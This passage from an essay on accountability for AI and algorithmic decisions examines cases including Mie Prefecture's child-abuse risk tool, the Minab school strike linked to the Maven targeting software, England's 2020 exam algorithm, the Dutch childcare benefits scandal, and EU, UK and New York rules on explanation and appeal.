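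Mie had built the tool because several small children in the prefecture died of abuse in 2012. A child guidance centre, as Japan calls its child-protection offices, had known of possible warning signs. Akira Suzuki, who ran a centre in Mie at the time, describes the response in METI Journal's *Utilizing AI to better protect children, anticipate child abuse risks* (2019). Staff began using a checklist of 15 danger signs, such as bruising above the neck. Any one sign meant that they should consider taking the child into custody. The AI tool grew out of this work and is separate from the national one that Japan shelved in 2025. Suzuki stressed that people would make the final decisions.

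The 39% was the share of similar past cases in which officials had taken the child into custody. Like Allegheny's score, it reflected what officials tend to do, not the chance that the girl would come to harm. It was not a recommendation to leave her at home either, and a worker could just as well have taken a removal rate of roughly two in five as a warning.

Mie Prefecture set up a committee of five, including a law professor, a lawyer and a child psychiatrist, and it met 15 times. Its report, *三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会報告書* (March 2024), gives an account very different from the newspapers'.

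The girl's mother gave birth at home in February 2019 without having seen a doctor, and eight days later left the baby at a hospital in Kumamoto that accepts infants whose parents cannot keep them. The girl spent two years in infants' homes. The child guidance centre let her go home in March 2021 and closed the case the same day. That autumn, staff at her nursery noticed that she could not stand on a sore leg. Her sister said an ogre had done it. A few weeks later, the girl burst into tears when her mother came to collect her, and clung to a member of staff.

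On 8 February 2022, the day before the girl's third birthday, the nursery reported bruises on both her cheeks and ears. She said her mother had done it. Officials should have seen the girl first, but instead they visited the mother to hear her explanation. They spoke to her at the front door and never looked at the bed and toy box where the injuries had supposedly happened. On the risk assessment form, they ticked "no" for things nobody had checked. The mother seemed so cooperative that they decided a talking-to was enough.

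The committee found that staff had hardly used the AI result in this decision. The result normally arrived the next day. Staff used their tablets mainly to share photographs and notes, and the login records showed no sign that the caseworker or any superior had looked at the AI result that day. Someone may have seen it later, but the records contradict the story that officials left the girl at home because of it.

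The worst failures came afterwards. The mother told the centre that raising the girl in her present state of mind might not be good for the child. The centre planned a home visit and considered offering respite care, but postponed the visit because of COVID, and the plan lapsed when a new caseworker took over. The girl stopped attending nursery altogether in July 2022. By December the centre knew this, and knew that she had missed a health check and that the nursery wanted someone to visit, but it only confirmed that her eldest sister was at school. A nursery worker saw the girl playing at home in January 2023, but nobody from the centre went. On 17 May, nine days before she died, the centre realised that it had been unable to see her for about ten months.

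The prefecture had an interest in clearing a tool it had paid for, so its findings deserve some caution. But the committee's explanation was more damaging to the prefecture than the newspapers' version, and login records are better evidence than officials' memories.

The committee recommended improving the tool, training staff to use it, and having officials see children in person. If the first story had stood, the obvious response would have been to scrap the tool, but that would not have helped the next child whom nobody visited. By the time the committee made these recommendations, the prefecture had decided that the centre or a partner agency would check in person on every child in its care.

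The tool was still flawed. Its results arrived a day too late to help officials decide, and somebody bought or tolerated a system that worked this way. The tool also compared cases using items from the risk assessment form. If staff ticked "no" for things they had not checked, the comparison probably made the girl's case look safer than it was. The committee could identify the people responsible for both problems by their jobs, and blaming only "the AI" would have excused them.

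### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two US cruise missiles had struck the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a slightly lower count of 156 dead, including 120 children.

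Human Rights Watch (2026) says the school bordered a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The building had once belonged to the base, and US officers set the target coordinates using outdated data, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Jordan Times' *What we know about the strike on an Iran school*. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, software from the US company Palantir that combines intelligence and recommends targets.

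Most of what the public knows about Maven's part comes from a Bloomberg investigation, whose sources had taken part in an internal Pentagon review. They said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site and that Maven included it among the recommended targets. According to the sources, some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted these recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and no specialist in civilian harm assessed the site. The claims are detailed and the sources were well placed to know, but the review remains secret, so nobody outside can check them.

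*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter, gives more details from Bloomberg. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst reportedly noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. By the time of the strike, Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one.

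Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a feature to Maven that checks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. This suggests that software could have done some of the checking, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective. David Petraeus, a retired US general with no known part in the operation, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

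President Trump at first suggested that Iran might have carried out the strike. In late June he said "I don't think it was us" and that he had not read the Pentagon's report, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press article published by 95.5 WSB. Yet by mid-March a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault, according to an official quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The military then opened a formal investigation.

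The Pentagon had published none of that investigation's findings by 26 November 2026. In June, senators sought to withhold the defence secretary's travel funds until he handed over the report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds*, 2026). More lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections, which took place on 3 November.

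Despite this silence, IBTimes UK ran an article in September headlined *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had publicly blamed nobody, and the article's own summary also lists old intelligence and cuts to civilian-harm staff. As in Mie, the headline presented AI as the main cause, but unlike in Mie, AI does seem to have played a part in Minab.

### Control, knowledge and account in the two cases

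| | Mie | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine did | Produced a figure that staff hardly used | Reportedly recommended the school as a target |
| Who had control | The child guidance centre, which could visit or seek custody | The people who approved targets, and the leaders who set the pace and the staffing |
| Who had knowledge | Several agencies had parts of it; the centre had enough to act by December 2022 | An analyst had reportedly seen the change; the official record was out of date |
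| Who has given an account | The prefecture's committee, in public | The UN mission and journalists; the Pentagon has published no findings |

Neither case fits Matthias's argument well. In Mie the machine had almost no influence. In Minab, if the reports are right, someone who knew that the database listed the site as a military base could have predicted that Maven might recommend it as a target. Outdated records misled armies long before AI, and people could have removed the school from the list.

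Knowledge is the harder condition. In both cases the organisation had warning signs that the decision-makers either did not receive or did not act on. Ignorance excuses people only if it isn't their own fault. An officer who approved the school as a target after a few minutes with a wrong record may have had no way of knowing it was a school. But those who cut the team that might have checked, or who demanded a thousand targets in a day, could foresee that some mistakes would get through, though not which ones. The county that chooses a threshold is in a similar position, but it can claim that it must screen every report somehow.

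Minab also shows how a task can go unassigned when people rely on software. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but Palantir says this was not its job. Each side could therefore believe the other was checking. A commander could have prevented this by asking, before the war began, who was responsible for the checks. A child-protection agency runs the same risk if social workers assume that a drafting tool detects contradictions in a file while its developer assumes that social workers look for them.

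Petraeus may well be right that a person made the final decision, but without the Pentagon's findings, saying so could put all the blame on that person. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that military operators have very little time to review each target, so the person who decided may turn out to be a crumple zone. Mie's caseworker was at similar risk. The committee noted that the worker was new to the case and that newly transferred staff received inadequate training and support. It also said at the outset that it was not there to criticise individuals.

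The report never says which officials, if any, deserve blame, and a relative might find this evasive. But an inquiry that does not punish people can make it easier for them to be honest, and this one produced a public month-by-month account. It came ten months after the girl's death, so the nine months that had passed since Minab would not be damning by themselves. If Bloomberg's report is correct, findings were held back because of an election, which is harder to defend.

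Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. In 1988, with no AI involved, the overwhelmed crew of a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Lewis says civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. Mie's officials assumed the girl was safe because her sister was at school. The prefecture could correct that assumption once the committee had described it. The families in Minab are still waiting for the Pentagon to say which assumptions led to their children's deaths.

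## Explanation, appeal and the law

Ten months after the girl died, Mie Prefecture's committee explained what had gone wrong. Most families need an explanation much sooner, while they can still get a decision changed. A mother who doesn't know why an agency is investigating her cannot point out that it has the wrong facts.

### Reasons that a family can challenge

Judges often review decisions by agencies that know far more about the subject than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, describes how American administrative law deals with this gap. A judge may be unable to tell whether an agency's decision was correct, but she can still check whether it considered all the evidence, followed its procedures and gave reasons. These must be the true reasons, not a plausible justification made up afterwards. The people affected also get a chance to take part,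 partly because they often know things the agency doesn't. Caputo proposes similar rules for AI systems that help govern AI, but they suit decisions about families at least as well.

Suppose an agency tells a mother that her family scored 18 out of 20. She can do nothing with that number. If the agency tells her the score was high mainly because of two reports about her address in 2019, she can reply that she moved in two years later. She may also think the agency investigates too many families with scores like hers, but to challenge the threshold for investigation, she has to know what it is and who chose it.

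Agencies can more easily give the true reasons for a predictive risk model's score than for a language model's answer, because the reasons a language model states may not be the ones behind its answer. With a risk model, an analyst can recalculate the score without a particular report and see how far it falls.

Appeals let a family correct a false record, and officials who expect to explain their decisions have reason to be more careful, though appeals don't always improve decisions, as the earlier figures on removals showed. A right to an explanation is separate from the moral right to a human decision, since an agency can explain what a machine did and a person can refuse to explain herself.

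### Who can object for a child

These procedures are designed for people who can read a letter, see what is wrong with it and complain. A three-year-old boy needs an adult to do this for him. Normally that would be a parent, but if a hotline screens out a report that his father beats him, the father won't appeal. His teacher might, if the agency tells her what it decided. Appeals will therefore do little for the children an agency has missed.

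Explaining a decision to a parent can also endanger the child. A full account of why an investigator contacted the family might reveal that a girl had shown her bruises to the school nurse. The agency may have to give the parent a shorter explanation and keep the full one for a judge or the girl's own lawyer. The girl also needs an explanation in words she understands.

Many countries give the child a representative once a case reaches court. English courts normally appoint a children's guardian, a social worker independent of the local authority, when the authority wants to take a child into care. But screening happens before any court case, so usually nobody represents the child at the stage where agencies most often use risk scores. An agency could partly fill this gap by letting an independent advocate read a random sample of the reports it had screened out and reopen them where necessary.

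The speed of an appeal also matters. A year-long appeal takes up a third of a three-year-old's life, and the child may have settled with another family by the time it ends.

### England's exam grades in 2020

Older pupils can object for themselves, and in August 2020 many did. Because of COVID-19, the government had cancelled that summer's exams in England, including A levels, which pupils usually take at eighteen and universities use to choose students. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools to estimate the grade each pupil would have got in each subject and to rank the pupils within it. The teachers' grades were generous overall, so Ofqual used an algorithm to keep the results in line with earlier years.

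For most classes, the algorithm ignored the teachers' grades and used only their ranking. It worked out how many pupils at the school should get each grade and then handed out the grades in order. If Ofqual had earlier exam results for all the pupils, the calculation was roughly

share of pupils getting a grade = C + (q − p).

C is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in the subject in recent years. The other two figures are predictions based on national patterns, where q is the share expected for this year's pupils given their earlier exam results, and p is the share expected for the school's previous pupils.

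If nobody at a school had recently got an A*, the top grade, in chemistry, C is 0. If this year's class is slightly stronger than usual, with a q of 5% and a p of 3%, the school's share of A* grades is 2%, which is less than half a pupil in a class of 20. The best pupil would probably get an A, even if she was the best chemist the school had ever taught. Her teachers could rank her first, but they couldn't raise the highest grade available.

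Where five or fewer pupils took a subject, past results were too unreliable to use, so Ofqual accepted the teachers' grades. For slightly larger classes, it used a mixture of the two. Small classes are more common in private schools, where the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives.

Ofqual released the results on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2%. Pupils could appeal only through their schools, and only on narrow grounds such as an error in the data. A teacher's belief that a pupil deserved a better grade was not a valid ground. The government promised that results in practice exams would count. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August but withdrew them the same day.

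Scotland had already abandoned a similar system. England followed on 17 August, after protests and threats of legal action, and pupils received the higher of their teachers' grade and the algorithm's. The share of A and A* grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, so the replacement was probably not accurate either. Ofqual's chair later told MPs that it had been a mistake to believe the public would ever accept the original plan.

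The algorithm kept national results fairly stable, as Ofqual intended. But a girl who had lost her place at medical school wanted to know why she in particular had got a B, and the reason may have been how other pupils at her school had done in earlier years.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents found it much harder to learn what had happened to them. The Dutch tax office pays working parents a childcare benefit. From 2013 it used a risk model to score applications, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. For some years the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials checking applications were not told why the model had picked a family.

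The model did not determine that anyone had committed fraud, and it selected only some of the victims. In 2014, for example, a fraud team stopped payments to about 300 parents because they used the same childminding agency, without having evidence against each parent.

The worst damage came from what officials did after selecting a family. If a mother had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid a few hundred euros of her own share, the tax office could demand the whole €10,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also refused many parents an affordable repayment plan by labelling their conduct deliberate or grossly negligent. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that the tax office had mostly blacked out.

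A model that treated citizens and foreigners equally would have spared some families but exposed others to the same demands. Under a gentler law, a wrongly flagged mother might have faced an irritating check and perhaps a small bill. The model discriminated when it helped choose whose papers officials examined, but officials, legislators and judges made the consequences ruinous. A parliamentary inquiry criticised all three groups in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

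The authorities also removed children from some of these families. Statistics Netherlands first counted 1,115 such removals among the children of recognised victims for the years 2015 to 2020. Later counts were higher, partly because the government had recognised more victims. The counts cannot show that the scandal caused the removals, because some would have happened anyway.

In 2022 Statistics Netherlands compared victims' families with other families whose records had looked similar beforehand. It found no sign that the scandal had made child-protection measures more likely on average. This is useful evidence against a large overall effect, but it depends on the records capturing the important differences between the families, and some of the comparison families may have been victims who had not come forward. The average also cannot show whether a particular mother lost her son because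 of her debts. Someone would have to read his file to see what part they played in the decision.

### EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws with suitable safeguards. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

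Recital 71, in the introduction to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, mentions a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions and says that such decisions "should not concern a child". Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no rights on their own, and Article 22, the binding rule on these decisions, doesn't mention children. European data protection authorities have treated the recital's sentence as a strong reason against fully automated decisions about children, but not as an absolute ban.

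These rules apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so they may not cover a score that only advises a person. Ofqual maintained that its grades were not automated decisions, because teachers and exam officials had taken part. A decision would usually fall outside Article 22 too if a supervisor weighed a risk score against a caller's account. But in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank that receives it draws strongly on it. The ruling would probably cover an agency whose staff almost always followed a score, but probably not Allegheny's, where supervisors rejected a third of the high-risk notices.

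Article 15 of the GDPR may help more families. A score about an identifiable person is personal data, so that person can normally ask for a copy, whether a human or an AI system made the final decision. National laws allow exceptions, for instance where disclosure could endanger a child.

### The EU's rules for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 clearly covers some systems that only advise. It sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, including those used for purposes listed in its Annex III, such as grading students, assessing eligibility for public benefits and helping judges apply the law. Developers must test and document these systems, and organisations that use them must tell people when a system makes or helps make a decision about them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

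*Essential Services*, a European Commission page of examples, includes a tool that flags benefit claims for possible fraud and leaves the decision to an official. The Commission treats the tool as high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay or refusal. The Dutch risk model worked in much the same way.

Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, does not name child-protection screening. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count social services such as childcare and housing support among the essential services that the Act covers. A model that decides which families get help could therefore be covered. But a European agency could argue that a tool for flagging possible child abuse falls outside these rules because parents do not apply to be investigated, even though the rules cover tools that flag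 parents who might overclaim benefits. If a court rejected that argument, the agency could not rely on the Act's exemption for merely preparatory tools, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

AI note-taking tools are more likely to be exempt. In one of the Commission's examples, a system summarises a conversation with someone applying for benefits, and the official who was present can check the summary. Exempting such a system is reasonable as long as the same official makes the decision.

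The guidelines are a non-binding draft with no formal timetable for adoption, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The high-risk duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says it postponed the duties. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

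The Act also contains a right to an explanation, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*. People who consider that a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when an official makes the decision, because the article covers any decision taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. It does not give people a right to have the decision changed. Because it depends on a system being high-risk, families will probably have to wait until the end of 2027 to use it.

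### British law and United Nations guidance

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. These allow most solely automated decisions if the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which most child-protection files contain.

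Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. They therefore don't cover a decision that a social worker makes after seriously considering a score, but they might cover one where she approves the score without reading the file. Unlike Recital 71, they don't specifically mention children.

In General Comment No. 25 (2021), on the digital environment, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child warns that profiling and automated decisions can discriminate against children when the data are biased or incomplete. It asks governments for complaint procedures that are free, safe, confidential and child-friendly, and that let children complain as a group. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and Children*, whose third version appeared in December 2025, sets ten requirements for AI that affects children, including transparency, explainability and accountability.

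| Law or guidance | Binding? | Does it cover a score that only advises a person? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Yes | Only if the decision draws strongly on the score |
| Recital 71 | Not by itself | Only as far as Article 22 does |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III | Yes, for listed uses; child-protection screening is not named |
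| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Yes | Not if a person is meaningfully involved |
| UN General Comment No. 25 | No, but it interprets a binding treaty | Yes |
| UNICEF guidance | No | Yes |

### Whether New York families may see their scores

American families cannot rely on these European rights. Since 2018, New York City's Administration for Children's Services has scored the children in its open investigations on how likely they are to suffer confirmed physical or sexual abuse within two years. A specialist unit has time to review about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year and takes the highest-scoring ones, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026).

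ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model flags a case, as The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) revealed. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, said that nothing in the documents its lawyers receive suggests that ACS used such a tool. The digital-rights group EFF objects to this secrecy.

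Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) reports that ACS sees no need for public oversight because the algorithms only prioritise cases for its staff to review. According to the city's disclosure, neither reviewers nor investigators see the scores, and reviewers look for gaps in routine practice. But a review can affect the family. An ACS spokeswoman told The Markup that reviewers may direct investigators to interview relatives and other contacts or to consult the agency's family-court lawyers. ACS has not studied whether the extra review makes removal more likely, and says such a study isn't feasible.

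The agency's own audit found that the model's predictions about hundreds of cases were more likely to be wrong than right, because severe harm is rare. It also found that the model identified past cases of harm better than older criteria did, such as whether a child was under a year old. But a mother whose family the model has wrongly flagged has good reason to want to know about it.

She would also want to know what counted against her. The Markup obtained documents describing 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood and the mother's age, in a model built on cases from 2013 and 2014, but the city's disclosure describes a model that uses only ACS's own records and was trained on investigations from 2012 to 2022. Defector still cited the older description in August 2026. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 279 variables remain. If ACS published the current list, critics could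 argue about the model it uses now.

Disclosing a score could bias the people handling the case. Allegheny hides its score from investigators for this reason, and a judge who found a score in a court file might hold it against the mother. ACS could avoid both problems by telling only the lawyers for the parents and the child, and by agreeing not to use the score as evidence. Telling the family after the investigation closes would be simpler. It would then be too late to challenge the investigation, but the family could ask ACS to correct any wrong records before someone reports the family again. A proposed state law, the Digital Fairness Act, would require agencies to inform people about automated tools and let them contest the decision.

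Secrecy is harder to defend for another ACS model, which the agency began using in February 2025. It scores children whose families have been receiving support services for about 100 days, and ACS can then send a specialist to the planning meetings of the families at highest risk. The city's disclosure lists a meaningful role for families among the purposes of these meetings but does not mention telling them about the score, so a mother could sit through the meeting without learning why the specialist was there.

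A low score can matter too. ACS uses another model to help find families for 100 housing vouchers, and a family that ranked too low may never know it missed a chance at a home.

### The UK barring service's summaries

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* requires central departments to put records of their algorithmic tools in a public register, but compliance is patchy. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) found no record there of two AI tools that the Home Office uses in asylum cases. It also reported that applicants cannot see or correct the AI summaries of their interviews.

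The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which keeps the lists of people barred by law from working with children or vulnerable adults, now uses AI to summarise new referrals, such as one from a school that has dismissed a teaching assistant. It published a record of the tool in October 2026, which Illingworth (2026) quotes at length in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*. The tool extracts the key information from the evidence and cites a document for each point. About 16 caseworkers use it when they first sort the cases, and they handle about 1,200 a month, or 75 each. According to the record, caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision.

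DBS tested the tool on invented data, 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real ones, but Illingworth found no published accuracy figure. The record lists over-reliance as a risk, which DBS addresses through training, management oversight and a rule that caseworkers must review the source material. Software also checks that the summary follows from the passages the tool retrieved. Illingworth objects that this check cannot catch a page the tool never retrieved, because the summary would still look complete and every citation would work.

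Even a perfect result on 140 cases would not rule this out. If the tool left out something decisive in 1% of referrals, a test of 140 cases would have about a 24% chance of finding no such omission. At that rate, DBS would receive about 12 summaries a month that left out something decisive.

An adult has a good chance of catching an error that counts against him. DBS says its barring decisions typically go through five stages, and that someone it is minded to bar receives the information it is relying on and has eight weeks to respond. But if a caseworker closes the case because the summary left out an earlier complaint, nobody will write to the children he might work with or their parents. According to the record, a sample of cases will get quality checks. These would protect children better if the checkers read the full files of closed cases before seeing the summaries, and if DBS published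 how often they found something missing.
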